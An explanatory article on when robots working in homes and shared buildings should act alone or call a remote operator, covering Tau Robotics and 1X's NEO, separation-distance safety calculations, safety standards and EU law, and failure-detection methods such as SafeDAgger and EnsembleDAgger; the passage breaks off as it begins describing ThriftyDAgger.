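# When a Robot Should Act Alone and When It Should Call a Remote Human Operator

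## How robots and remote operators share control

Companies increasingly use robots around people in homes, warehouses and other shared buildings. The robots run on learned software that handles most situations but fails in some, so companies keep human operators available remotely. An operator at a desk, often wearing a virtual-reality headset, sees the robot's camera feed and can answer a question, choose the next step or move the robot's arms directly. The engineering problem is deciding when to involve the operator. This problem predates humanoid household robots. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a study of how to divide a few people's attention among many learning robots, listed Amazon, Nimble, Plus One, Waymo and Zoox as companies already using remote supervisors, for work ranging from warehouse orders to self-driving taxis.

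In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a cleaning robot is vacuuming a living room when its hose catches on a chair leg. The robot pulls twice, but the chair moves and the hose stays caught, so it stops and calls a remote operator. The operator, some miles away, looks through the robot's cameras, backs it up, lifts the hose clear and returns control. This case shows most of the difficulties of sharing control. Perhaps the robot should have stopped after the first pull, or it waited in a doorway for four minutes, or somebody was sitting in the chair.

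Two home robots of 2026 come close to this pattern, but the companies say that neither system relies on the robot to call a remote operator.

### Tau Robotics in San Francisco

The startup Tau Robotics began sending humanoid robots into San Francisco homes in late July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reports that the pilot was open to 1,000 households and that technicians in VR goggles supervise the software and step in when a robot gets stuck. Maxam (2026) wrote in December, in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*, that Tau says the operator decides when to let the robot do a task alone and when to take over and steer.

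Tau's statements about which tasks need a person are not entirely consistent. In August its chief executive, Alexander Koch, told CBS News that the robot did not know how to walk upstairs or where to vacuum, and that people mostly directed such things. In September, Newsit's *Ρομπότ στο Σαν Φρανσίσκο κάνει σκούπισμα, σφουγγάρισμα και το σπίτι «λαμπίκο»* relayed a Reuters report that lists wiping surfaces, vacuuming and mopping among the robot's tasks. The report says the robot also loads and empties the dishwasher, makes beds, changes sheets, cleans the toilet and scrubs the bathtub with a teleoperator's help. It also describes the robot moving on stairs. By November Cornelia Weinzierl, a cofounder, had told MIT Technology Review that the robot could vacuum and mop with no human help, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco*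 (2026).

The software may have improved between August and November. The statements are also consistent if a person picks the area, the robot does the vacuuming strokes, and an operator steers it up the stairs. This second explanation is an inference from the wording, since "vacuums without help" can describe quite different amounts of human work.

A reporter from the same magazine booked a visit. The robot struggled on the building's front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Weinzierl blamed heat, which had shut down the remote operator's equipment. If she was right, much of the fault lay with the remote support rather than the robot. A second visit went more smoothly, Newsroom America reports, though the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over.

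### 1X's NEO

NEO is a humanoid robot that the California company 1X sells for $20,000 or rents for $499 a month. 1X says owners can schedule a "1X Expert" to guide NEO through any chore it does not yet know, according to Robotics 24/7's *1X announces NEO consumer-ready humanoid robot pre-order details, with $200 deposit*. But 1X had not specified which functions would run fully autonomously, OODA Loop's *1X Neo household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* noted.

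The technology reviewer Marques Brownlee counted two fully autonomous tasks in what 1X had shown of NEO, opening the door to guests and taking away a plastic cup, according to The Jerusalem Post. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* says a task longer than roughly thirty seconds is probably too much for NEO alone. In November, the Czech site SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reported that the first owners would get a robot with only basic skills and with cooking blocked. An expert can connect only after the owner books a session and then admits them by voice or phone. Lights on the robot's head change colour while the expert is connected.

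Almost all of this describes NEO before it reached customers. In April, 1X (2026) announced that robots from its new factory were going to its laboratory and to internal home testing, and that it planned to ship to customers later in the year. Tau's service is better evidence of what happens in strangers' homes, although it had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings by November.

### Four kinds of human help

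The lightest kind of help is monitoring, in which a person watches and intervenes only if something goes wrong. Koch told CBS News that Tau's technicians watch to keep people and robots from getting too close to each other.

In remote guidance, the operator supplies an answer, a waypoint or a choice between plans, and the robot acts on it by itself. For example, an operator might tell a robot which rug to vacuum. This takes seconds, and the robot's software still controls its balance, its grip and the path of its arm.

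In teleoperation, the operator controls the robot's movements directly. Tau uses a form of it for beds and laundry. A pilot performs the motions, and sensors transmit them to the robot, which copies them. The operator can do things the robot has no skill for, but has to attend to that one robot throughout the task and rely on what the cameras show.

Remote operators cannot fix some failures. A robot that has fallen behind a sofa or snapped a finger joint needs a hard reset, meaning someone must physically intervene before it can continue. In a warehouse, a floor worker does this, but a home has no such worker. Tau requires an adult to stay for the whole visit, according to PYMNTS, and that adult may be the nearest person who can help when a robot fails, whether or not Tau intends the rule for that purpose.

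Hoque and colleagues model the last two kinds mathematically, and much of the later work builds on their model. At each timestep a robot is in some state *s*, which represents everything relevant about its situation. A function *c(s)* equals 1 if the robot is in a fault state, where it can make no further progress, and 0 otherwise. A person assigned to the robot teleoperates it when *c(s)* = 0 and performs a hard reset when *c(s)* = 1. Teleoperation takes one timestep of human time per action, and a hard reset takes a fixed number, *t_R*. Suppose a timestep is one second and a floor worker needs five minutes to walk over and set a fallen robot upright. Then *t_R* is 300, and preventing the fall with thirty seconds of teleoperation saves four and a half minutes of human time. The model assumes that one pool of people does both jobs, which simplifies the math but is rarely true of a building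 whose operators work in another city.

A soft reset, in their terms, is a reset the robot can perform alone, such as starting again when a new bin arrives on an assembly line. It does not count as help.

### Who decides when control changes hands

A robot's policy is the program that turns what it senses into its next action. Engineers usually train the policy on data such as recordings of people doing the task, so its behaviour in an unfamiliar kitchen is hard to predict from reading the code. Hoque and colleagues define a fleet as a set of independent robots running the same policy in parallel. Every robot in the fleet shares the policy's weaknesses, so a new type of cupboard handle may produce forty calls to operators in a morning instead of one.

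A rollout is a recorded run of the robot acting under its own policy. An intervention is any period in which a person corrects or controls the robot, whoever started it. In the vacuuming case, the recording contains a rollout that ends with the caught hose, an intervention of perhaps a minute, and then more rollout. Engineers need to keep these separate, because if they log only "living room vacuumed", the operator's work will be attributed to the policy.

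Control is human-gated when a person watching the robot decides when to take over and when to give control back. Tau says its service works this way. The robot does not have to judge when it needs help, and the person may notice something the robot's policy does not respond to, such as a toddler at the edge of the picture. But people tire and cannot focus on many robots at once, so Hoque and colleagues judge human-gated methods unsuitable for large fleets.

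In robot-gated control, software on the robot decides when to call a human operator. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that picks and stows warehouse goods, calls for a person in the rare cases when it cannot handle an item, according to Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works*, a survey of robot capabilities from early 2026. One operator can serve many robots this way because nobody has to watch the ones that are doing well. The drawback is that a robot whose software does not detect a problem carries on without calling for help.

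NEO fits neither description well, because the owner books the expert before the chore begins, based on a guess about what the robot can do. Booking ahead helps privacy, since no stranger views the camera feed unannounced, but it doesn't help a robot that gets stuck on a chore the owner thought it could do alone.

### What a call costs, and what it costs not to call

A robot that carries on alone may fail at the task, break something or hurt someone, but calling a remote operator whenever it is in doubt is a poor remedy. In the model of Hoque and colleagues, each person can help only one robot at a time, so a needless call from one robot delays a necessary one from another. A robot waiting for help in a corridor or on a staircase is also a hazard. In a home, every call lets the operator see into someone's rooms.

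Having a human operator take over does not guarantee a good result. In an early press trial, the robot NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. SMARTmania reports that a human operator was controlling all of those movements. The operator sees through cameras, feels little or nothing of what the robot's hands touch, and may have taken over only a second ago, in the middle of a movement that the robot's software began. A late intervention can be worse than none. For example, an operator who takes control of the arm while it is lowering a full pan may turn an awkward placement into a spill.

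The robot should compare what it would probably do alone with what it would probably do with this operator, after this delay. A robot with a one-in-five chance of failing to fold a towel should often just try, because a badly folded towel does little harm. The same chance of dropping a glass bowl beside a child is harder to accept, because the child could be hurt.

### Failing the task and hurting someone

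That last comparison depends on distinguishing task failure from physical harm. They can occur together, as when a robot drops a pan on someone's foot, but either can occur alone.

Tau's robot failed at its task on its first visit to the magazine's reporter, but no injury was reported. It stalled on the stairs and went home, and Tau waived the charge. A robot could also complete its task and still hurt someone, for example by wiping every kitchen counter and then pinching a child's hand. Ken Goldberg, a Berkeley robotics professor who co-wrote *Fleet-DAgger*, told CBS News that if someone tries to pick up one of these robots, it can reach out and pinch them with its grippers. He was describing a hazard, not an incident at Tau. He also said that humanoids are heavier than they look, and that a fallen one may thrash and strike people as it tries to get up.

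Much of the research on when a robot should call an operator measures only the risk of task failure. *Fleet-DAgger*, for example, defines fault states as those in which the robot can make no further progress, such as when it is stuck at the side of the road or has damaged hardware. A collision that bruises a passer-by but leaves the robot able to drive would not necessarily count as a fault, so a low estimated risk of task failure is not evidence that the robot is safe for people nearby.

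Protective measures often deliberately put safety ahead of finishing the task. Tau's technicians can put a robot into a "safety mode" that makes it lie down on the floor. This ends the cleaning, so it counts as a task failure, but it may well be the right thing to do near a person. Safety mode depends on a watching technician and working equipment, so it could have been unavailable on the day the operator's equipment overheated while the robot was on the stairs.

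### What indoor robots could do by late 2026

In September 2026, researchers at Stanford and Caltech demonstrated a humanoid working alone indoors. In *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a Unitree G1, a commercially made humanoid, tidied a kitchen that the system had not seen before. A common design for such robots has three layers: a large vision-language model that interprets the instruction, a vision-language-action model (VLA) that turns the interpretation into commands, and a fast controller that moves the body. HomeBody has no VLA. Instead, OpenAI's frontier model, Astra, chooses directly from a library of ready-made skills such as navigating, picking, placing and opening a drawer.

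The robot first explores the room, recording video, depth images and laser scans. Astra uses these to build a simulated copy of the kitchen, which serves as a memory of things no longer in view. A person then gives an ordinary instruction. In one task, the robot gathered coffee bags on the kitchen island and threw away spoiled cartons. In the other, a person asked it to fetch some forgotten medicine, without saying where it was, and to throw out a bad carton. The robot located the right drawer from stored images, opened it, handed over the medicine and discarded the carton. The model receives the outcome of each skill and can revise the plan if a grasp fails. In remote guidance, an operator chooses the next step after a failure, so a system like this could plausibly remove some calls for guidance, though it helps less when a robot has fallen over.

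Two filmed tasks show that the system can complete them, but not how often it does. Long chores can fail often even when each action usually succeeds. If tidying a kitchen takes 20 separate actions and each succeeds 95% of the time, independently, the whole job succeeds in 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of attempts. At 99% per action, the figure is 82%. If the robot can retry each failed action once, with the original 95% chance of success, each action succeeds 99.75% of the time and the whole job 95%. Retrying therefore helps a great deal, but only if the robot notices that the first attempt failed and the object is still intact and within reach, as with a dropped carton but not a smashed bottle.

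Videos also leave out things that a measured trial would report. Several of the HomeBody clips are sped up, and the page labels them as such. Goldberg said that viewers of Tau's prerecorded videos cannot tell whether the footage is sped up, whether a human is behind the scenes, or whether the company arranged the room so that the robot would succeed that time. According to Maxam, one of the clips, of a robot climbing out of a minivan, was sped up. On 1X's website NEO appears to vacuum, fold laundry and unload a dishwasher, but OODA Loop cautions that people may end up handling some of those chores. The clearest case of non-disclosure is Tesla's. At an event in October 2024, its Optimus robots poured drinks and chatted with guests while people controlled part of their work remotely, and Elon Musk did not mention this on stage, SMARTmania recalls.

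Measured reliability is highest in buildings that suit the robot. Epoch AI, relying on interviews with roboticists, put it above 99%, and possibly at 99.9%, for warehouse picking and unloading. At 1,000 items a shift, a robot would fail ten times at 99% and once at 99.9%. A humanoid from Figure sorted parcels for an uncut hour at a claimed 95% accuracy, about four times slower than an average worker. Success averaged around 52% on a set of hard household-style tasks from Physical Intelligence, which included using a key. Epoch AI judged laundry folding and tidying the household chores closest to real deployment, but current products rely on people even for these. New Atlas reports that Weave's Isaac 0, a stationary laundry-folding robot for the home, has a teleoperator step in to neaten the last stage of the fold.

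These percentages don't measure injury rates. Vulcan, among the most capable machines in the survey, works in a zone with no people in it, so its success at picking is little evidence of what would happen if someone reached into its path. A living room has no such zone, so safety there has to come from limits on the robot itself.

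## Set limits on what the robot may do unsupervised in a shared building

Before a robot starts work in a building, the company running it has to decide which actions the robot may take unsupervised. Tau's chief executive told CBS News that the company was still finding out what its robot could do: "we are not entirely sure ourselves where the limits are." A company can set safety limits before it knows this, because they depend mainly on how badly an action could hurt someone, which engineers can estimate before they know how often the policy succeeds. A robot that delivers 999 out of 1,000 cups of tea without a spill may still scald a child when it spills one.

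### Sorting actions by the harm they could cause

Engineers can start with the worst injury an action could plausibly cause, even if a milder one is far more likely. A dropped kettle, unlike a dropped sponge, can put someone in hospital.

They then ask whether anyone can undo the result. A bruise heals, but a bad burn leaves a scar. It also matters whether the robot can safely abandon the action halfway. A robot pushing a vacuum cleaner can stop almost anywhere on the floor, but one climbing stairs can't safely stop in the middle of a step.

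The limits should also depend on who is nearby. Warehouse staff usually have training and know to keep clear. A small child may run straight at the robot, and a patient in bed may be unable to move away. A visitor to an apartment block never agreed to be near a robot. The resident who booked the cleaning may accept some risk in her own kitchen, but she cannot accept it on behalf of a neighbour in the hallway.

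With those answers, the company can give each action one of four rules:

- The robot may act alone if the worst plausible injury is minor, or if nobody is within reach and the robot can stop when someone arrives.
- It may act alone at reduced speed or force if people may be close, but slower or weaker movement makes a serious injury implausible.
- It may act only with an operator watching if a person can see the danger coming well ahead, for instance by checking that a staircase is empty.
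- It may never take the action if a serious injury remains plausible whatever the robot or the operator does.

These rules are examples, and a company would need a risk assessment of its own robot and building to apply them. The second and third rules also depend on how quickly the robot or a remote operator can prevent a collision.

### How much distance a moving robot needs

Safety engineers in factories use a quantity called the protective separation distance. It is the smallest gap at which a robot can still stop before it touches a person who keeps walking towards it. The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for robots that share a workspace with people. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, give it as

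*S_p* = *S_h* + *S_r* + *S_s* + *C* + *Z_d* + *Z_r*

Here *S_h* is the distance the person covers before the robot has stopped, *S_r* is the distance the robot covers before it starts to brake, and *S_s* is its braking distance. *C* is a margin for the person's reach, since a hand may arrive before the body does, and *Z_d* and *Z_r* are margins for errors in locating the person and the robot.

If no sensor measures a person's speed, engineers assume 1.6 m/s when the person is more than half a metre from the robot and 2.0 m/s when the person is closer.

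Take a robot moving at 1 m/s that reacts in 0.1 s and then brakes over 0.2 m. Steady braking from that speed takes 0.4 s, so the robot needs 0.5 s in all to detect the person and stop. In that time:

- the person walks 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 m;
- the robot travels 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 m before it brakes;
- the robot travels another 0.2 m while braking.

The total is 1.1 m, plus the measurement margins. A robot arm's error in its own position is typically 0.1 mm, according to *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot*. Errors in locating the person matter more because the scanner has limited resolution. A robot that walks around a building also has to estimate where it is, so its own position error is probably larger than an arm's.

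Most of the 1.1 m comes from the person's movement. A child running at 3 m/s would raise the total to 1.8 m. Slowing the robot helps mainly because it can then stop sooner. At 0.3 m/s, with the same reaction time and brakes, it stops within 0.22 s and travels about 5 cm. Even at the higher assumed walking speed of 2.0 m/s, the person covers 0.44 m in that time, so the total falls to about half a metre plus margins.

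Engineers have to use the system's longest possible reaction time, because some reactions will be slower than the average. Bricher and Müller measured the reaction time with a light bulb. The robot's controller switched on the bulb, a camera system detected the flash, and the robot slowed down. The delay was longest when the bulb flashed just after the camera took an image, because the system then had to repeat most of its processing. In the worked example, an extra half-second of delay would add 1.3 m, more than doubling the distance.

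In a narrow corridor, a robot often cannot keep that far from people. When factory robots cannot keep their distance, engineers limit the robots' speed and force so that any contact stays below the force and pressure that would injure the body part touched. Bricher and Müller combined the two methods in a system that used a camera to locate individual body parts and slowed a robot arm as a person came closer. In a screwdriving task, the system cut the time per cycle by up to 15% compared with conventional safety equipment.

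Cameras are appealing partly because they can distinguish people from objects. Ordinary laser scanners cannot tell a trolley from a person, and *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* explains that a robot also has to slow down when another robot or a vehicle enters its workspace. But a learned detector that mistakes a person for a trolley could cause an injury. Bricher and Müller describe their system as a feasibility study, not a certified safety system.

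### Why an operator cannot be the protection against collision

A reasonable assumption is that an operator looking after several robots needs ten seconds to notice an alert, understand the picture and press stop. In that time, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 16 m and the robot in the example covers 10 m. If they are moving towards each other, they close a gap of 26 m, which is longer than most rooms.

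An operator who is already watching the right robot does better, but still not well enough. If one second passes between the danger appearing on screen and the robot starting to brake, the required distance is about 3.4 m, three times what the onboard system needs. The connection may also fail, or the camera may be pointing the wrong way.

Collision protection therefore has to be a safety function, meaning an onboard protection that works whatever the policy or the operator does. It has to override the operator's commands too, since a person steering the arm remotely may not see a child beside it. The Machinery Regulation (European Union, 2026) requires an autonomous mobile machine's control system to perform the safety functions "by itself", even when a remote supervisor gives the orders.

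Tau's technicians, whose job includes keeping people and robots apart, may well notice someone wandering towards the robot from across a room, but they could not reliably stop the robot in time if a child ran out from behind a sofa.

Operators are more useful against dangers that build slowly. They can spot that a robot has left a tap running or parked across an exit, and a ten-second delay rarely matters in such cases.

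### The Knightscope collision

In July 2016, a security robot and a 16-month-old boy collided at the Stanford Shopping Center in California. The robot, a Knightscope K5, is five feet tall and weighs 300 pounds (136 kg) (Crowe, 2016, *K5 Security Robot Runs Over Toddler at California Mall*). The boy had a swollen foot and a scraped leg. His mother told a local television station that his foot was not broken (Fortune, 2016).

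The family and the company disagree about how it happened. The mother alleged that the robot hit the boy's head, knocked him face down, and kept moving, running over his right foot. Knightscope said in a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database that the robot veered left to avoid the boy, who then ran backwards into its front quarter. A company representative also said that the robot's video showed it veering away and stopping before the boy ran into it, according to KTVU's *Shopping center docks security robots after child injured in accident*.

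The mother also said a security guard had told her the same robot had hurt another child days earlier. After the collision, the centre's two robots stayed docked while Knightscope apologised and called the event a "freak accident".

The K5 carried cameras, thermal sensors, a laser range finder and radar, so a lack of sensors did not cause the collision. If the mother's account is right, the robot kept moving after it touched a child, when an onboard safety function should have stopped it. If Knightscope's account is right, stopping was not enough, because a toddler can be hurt by running into a heavy machine that is standing still. Keeping farther away or having a softer body might have helped. On either account, the collision happened too fast for a remote operator to prevent it.

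One collision is not enough to estimate how often such robots injure people. The robot involved also had wheels, so it would stay upright if somebody switched it off.

### Why cutting power can make a humanoid more dangerous

For most industrial arms, cutting the power is a safe response to trouble because brakes lock the joints and hold the arm in place. A two-legged humanoid, however, stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. A draft ISO standard for such machines describes them as robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power". Pressing the emergency stop on a humanoid may therefore make it fall on the person who pressed it.

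If a robot 1.5 m tall, with its weight spread evenly, topples without bending, its head hits the floor at about 6.6 m/s, far faster than the robot walks. This rough estimate comes from the formula √(3*gL*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *L* is the robot's height. A real robot would probably bend at the knees and hips, and might fall more slowly.

The separation distance also doesn't account for the fall. The 1.1 m in the earlier example only lets the robot stop just before it touches the person. If it then loses its balance, the person is standing where it will land. To keep people out of reach of a falling robot, engineers would have to add its height, which brings the gap to 2.6 m before margins. Many living rooms don't have that much space on every side.

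A humanoid therefore needs a way to stop that either keeps its balance motors running or lowers it to the floor in a controlled way. Tau's safety mode lowers the robot, but the robot needs clear floor to lie on. The same problem arises whenever the robot enters a safe hold, the state in which it waits for help.

Goldberg warned that a fallen humanoid may thrash as it gets up, and also told CBS News, "You wouldn't want this thing anywhere near a child or a baby." A sensible limit is to keep a fallen robot down until someone confirms that the space around it is clear.

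His other warning was that the grippers could pinch someone who tries to pick the robot up. Separation distance does not prevent this, because the person has chosen to touch the robot, which may already be standing still. The robot needs limits on how hard its grippers can close and a way to sense that they have closed on something soft.

The closest thing to an incident among current home robots is NEO's near-fall at the dishwasher, which happened while a human operator was in control.

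*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focus on physical safety, including joints that yield on contact and controllers that cope with hardware failures and falls.

### Five actions in one building

The table shows how the four rules apply to five things a two-legged humanoid might do while working in an apartment block with a lift and a shared staircase. The robot can detect people and stop by itself, but it can also fall.

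| Action | Worst plausible injury | Can it stop safely halfway? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuuming an empty room | Someone comes in and trips over the hose | Yes, almost anywhere | Alone |
| Passing a fire door | The door hits someone, or the robot blocks an escape route | Not in the doorway | Alone, at reduced speed and force |
| Climbing stairs | The robot falls on someone below | No | Only with an operator watching |
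| Carrying a hot drink in an open cup | A severe scald | Only if it brakes gently | Never |
| Using a lift with people in it | The robot falls on someone who cannot step away | Yes, but people remain within reach | Never |

The robot can safely vacuum unsupervised only while the room is empty. A room with a baby asleep in a cot counts as occupied, even if the baby isn't moving. The robot has to keep checking for people, and it should slow down or stop if somebody walks in.

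A fire door closes itself to hold back smoke and flames, and it often stands on an escape route. The robot usually cannot see who is behind the door, so it should push slowly and gently. It should enter only if it can clear the doorway in one movement, because a robot that stalls there holds the door open and blocks the way out, which could be deadly in a fire. If the robot gets stuck, an operator may be able to steer it clear, but a floor worker may have to pull it out. Once an alarm sounds, the robot should not use the door.

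An operator cannot catch a robot that falls on the stairs, but can look up and down the staircase before the climb and refuse to start if anyone is on it. An adult on site then has to keep people off until the robot has finished. If nobody can do that, as may happen on a shared staircase at a busy hour, the robot must not use the stairs. The robot also has to be able to finish the flight, or get down safely, without a connection, in case the operator's equipment fails, as Tau says its own did in the heat.

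A remote operator could not keep a hot drink from spilling, because it spills in a fraction of a second. The robot's emergency stop can itself cause the spill. Braking from 1 m/s over 0.2 m means slowing at 2.5 m/s², which tilts the surface of the liquid by about 14 degrees. In a mug 8 cm wide, the drink rises about 1 cm at the leading edge, and higher if it sloshes, so a full mug will spill.

Moving more slowly and braking more gently solves that problem, but the robot then needs slightly more separation than the faster robot with hard brakes. A robot travelling at 0.3 m/s and slowing at 0.5 m/s² raises the drink by only 2 mm, but it takes 0.7 s to react and stop, so it needs about 1.2 m of separation. A wheeled robot that cannot topple, carrying the drink in a sealed flask, could reasonably move up to the reduced-speed rule.

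A small lift car may be only 1.1 m wide and 1.4 m deep, so with two people aboard it is hard to keep even the half-metre of clearance that a slow robot needs. Nobody can leave between floors. Waiting for an empty lift removes the risk and delays the robot by only a minute or two. If someone steps in after the robot, it should stand still until they get out.

Stricter rules could apply to the same five actions elsewhere. On a hospital ward, a patient with a walking frame may be unable to get out of the robot's way, and a fall that would bruise a healthy adult may break the patient's hip.

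### What the international standards cover

The separation formula belongs to a set of factory rules that do not cover homes or public buildings. ISO published the current version of its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218-1, in February 2025. The standard does not apply where the public, or adults who are not at work there, have access, and it also excludes healthcare robots, service robots and consumer products (ISO, 2025). The companion standard on installing the robots, ISO 10218-2, has a similar exclusion. According to The Robot Report, the new edition incorporates the requirements of ISO/TS 15066 for robots working close to people.

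A company should probably still use the formula to design a home robot, but meeting ISO 10218 would not show that the robot is safe around a family.

The more relevant standard for a home is ISO 13482. Its current edition, from 2014, covers "personal care robots", according to *Robotics*, a page from the German standards body DIN. A revision extends it to service robots in personal and commercial use, with requirements for physical contact between robots and people. ISO registered the final draft on 24 July 2025, according to DPS's *ISO/FDIS 13482*. In June 2026, ISO still listed the draft as awaiting approval and the 2014 edition as in force.

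ISO is writing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance. According to BSI, the British standards body, the existing standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks do not cover the hazards of these robots. In June 2026, the new standard was at the committee draft stage, so national standards bodies were still commenting on it.

Even when finished, ISO 25785-1 would not cover the robot in the apartment block, because the draft applies only to industrial workplaces that keep the public out. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls, so it would not cover a fully teleoperated humanoid even in a factory. For homes, the draft refers companies to standards such as ISO 13482. Sárosi's review also found that standards lag behind the technology.

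### What European law requires, and from when

ISO standards are generally voluntary. EU regulations bind companies that sell robots in the EU, but they do not govern Tau's service in San Francisco.

The Machinery Regulation will replace the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). A Northern Ireland Assembly document confirms that the regulation will also apply in Northern Ireland.

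Some home robots may not count as machinery. The Commission's 2021 proposal excluded many household appliances that other EU product laws already cover, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)202*. A manufacturer of a humanoid for housework would have to establish whether its robot is such an appliance. A humanoid working in a hotel or hospital would be harder to classify as a household appliance.

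The EU's AI Act separately requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. In July 2026, a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI changed when and how that requirement applies to robots. The Act's high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed sensitive areas, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

The Omnibus moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where the high-risk technical duties, and so the later date, do not apply directly. Instead, the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the section of the AI Act that contains the human oversight duty, but EUROGIP cautions that their effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

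These future requirements will cover high-risk AI that serves as a safety component or is itself a product under the Machinery Regulation. A vision system that detects people is clearly a safety component. A policy that only decides how to fold a towel may not be one, though a whole robot could be harder to classify.

The Machinery Regulation has its own rules on supervision, which apply before 2028. It defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with a mode in which all the essential safety functions work without an operator's constant involvement. Such machinery must stay inside a protected enclosure or carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment requires it. A family home can hardly be a protected enclosure, so a robot there would need the detectors.

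Where relevant, the machine must also have a "supervisory function" that lets a person check on it remotely without watching constantly. The supervisor may use it only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. These commands may work only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or by camera, and the machine's protective devices are operating. The machine must not be able to run unless the supervisory function is active.

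Today's remote operators do much more than that list of commands allows, such as steering an arm around a dishwasher. A person who does that seems to fit the regulation's definition of a "driver", which includes someone guiding a machine by remote control, and different rules then apply. A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control, or if the machine receives a stop signal, detects a fault in a safety-related part, or doesn't receive a regular confirmation signal in time. If the machine is a humanoid, the automatic stop must not make it fall.

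Remote guidance is harder to classify. An operator who tells the robot which rug to vacuum does more than stop it, start it or move it to safety, but does not drive it. This reading is based on the regulation's definitions, and regulators may decide otherwise.

The supervisory function must also alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations that need a person to intervene, including those that have not happened yet. To meet that requirement, a company's robot must recognise these situations early enough to report them.

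## Detect that the robot needs help

Before a robot can call an operator, its software must detect a measurable sign of trouble. Most detectors check for signs that the robot will fail its task, while the onboard safety functions are meant to prevent injuries.

### Timers that notice a lack of progress

The simplest detector is a timer. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a robot exploring unknown ground. It raises an alert when the robot has moved less than 4 cm in more than 12 seconds, or when the explored area has not grown for 10 seconds. The area rule catches a robot that keeps moving back and forth over the same ground.

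Timers are easy to explain, and people use similar cues. Operators in the same study mostly stepped in when they saw the robot stop, slow down or revisit places. But a timer reacts only after the time has run out, and a robot can fail while moving quickly. In simulated tests of *SAFE* (2025), a failure detector for VLAs, two policies missed their grasp and then tried to put down an object they were not holding. Timers also raise false alarms, for instance when a robot is correctly waiting for an empty lift.

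Timers can look much better at detecting failures in a laboratory than they are. The popular simulator LIBERO ends a run as soon as the robot succeeds but lets a failing run continue to the time limit, so a detector that only counted elapsed time would separate successes from failures perfectly. *SAFE* removes this advantage by cutting all runs of a task to the same length before scoring them.

### Predicted disagreement with a human

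A robot could call for help earlier if its software could predict when an operator would act differently from the robot. SafeDAgger, a 2017 algorithm, tries to predict this. It is named after DAgger (dataset aggregation), a training method that keeps adding human corrections to the policy's training data.

In SafeDAgger, as described in *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the robot calls for help when a classifier predicts that the policy's action would differ from the human's by more than a threshold. An action is a list of numbers, such as how far to move the gripper in each direction. To train the classifier, engineers compare the human's action in each recorded state with the one the policy would have chosen. The classifier learns to predict from the state alone whether the difference exceeds the threshold.

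The size of the difference doesn't reliably indicate how much it matters. A gripper crossing open space can harmlessly pass 5 cm to the left of the human's path, but the same 5 cm at the handle of a cup means a missed grasp. SafeDAgger also calls the operator often, marking about 20% of states as unsafe at its recommended threshold. Because it uses the same threshold to return control, the robot and the operator may swap control repeatedly.

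LazyDAgger, from 2021, keeps the classifier but changes how control returns to the robot. Once an operator is steering, the software can compare the policy's action directly with the operator's, so it no longer has to predict the disagreement. Control returns only when the difference falls below a stricter threshold, which Hoque and colleagues set at a quarter of the threshold for calling the operator.

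Neither algorithm works well when more than one action would be fine. Suppose a chair blocks the robot's way, and operators pass it on the left half the time and on the right the other half. If the robot plans to go left, its plan will differ from the operators' choice half the time, although both routes work.

### Disagreement among several policies

EnsembleDAgger (2019) estimates novelty, meaning how far the present situation is from those in the training data. Engineers train several policies on different random samples of the same demonstrations. The policies tend to choose similar actions in situations that resemble the demonstrations and to disagree in situations where they had few similar examples to learn from, so the variance of their actions serves as a measure of novelty.

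The chair is a problem for this method too. With left coded as −1 and right as +1, if three of five policies choose left and two choose right, the variance is 0.96, the highest that five such policies can produce. The robot would call for help even though all five have found a way round the chair.

The opposite error, not calling when the robot needs help, is worse. Engineers often train policies to minimise the squared difference from the demonstrated action. If half the demonstrations pass the chair on one side (−1) and half on the other (+1), the average, 0, minimises this error but sends the robot straight into the chair. All five policies may learn this average, in which case the variance is close to zero and the robot doesn't call. Newer policies that generate one plausible action at a time can avoid this averaging, but several samples from such a policy will still vary widely at the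 chair.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models*, plotted the variance of an ensemble during a kitchen task. The variance fluctuated sharply, rising when the gripper was not aimed at the object and when the arm was too stiff to bend down, but also during two normal movements.

### Familiar danger and harmless novelty

Even a perfect measure of novelty would not be enough to detect when a robot needs help. A new tablecloth can make a kitchen look unlike anything in the training data, yet the robot may still wipe the table well. On a narrow shelf that leaves little room for error, one glass in twenty may fall even if the training data contains hundreds of attempts to put a glass there.

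Hoque and colleagues call such places bottlenecks. One of their examples is moving an eating utensil close to a person's mouth.

### How ThriftyDAgger decides when to call

ThriftyDAgger measures both novelty and task risk. It works as follows.

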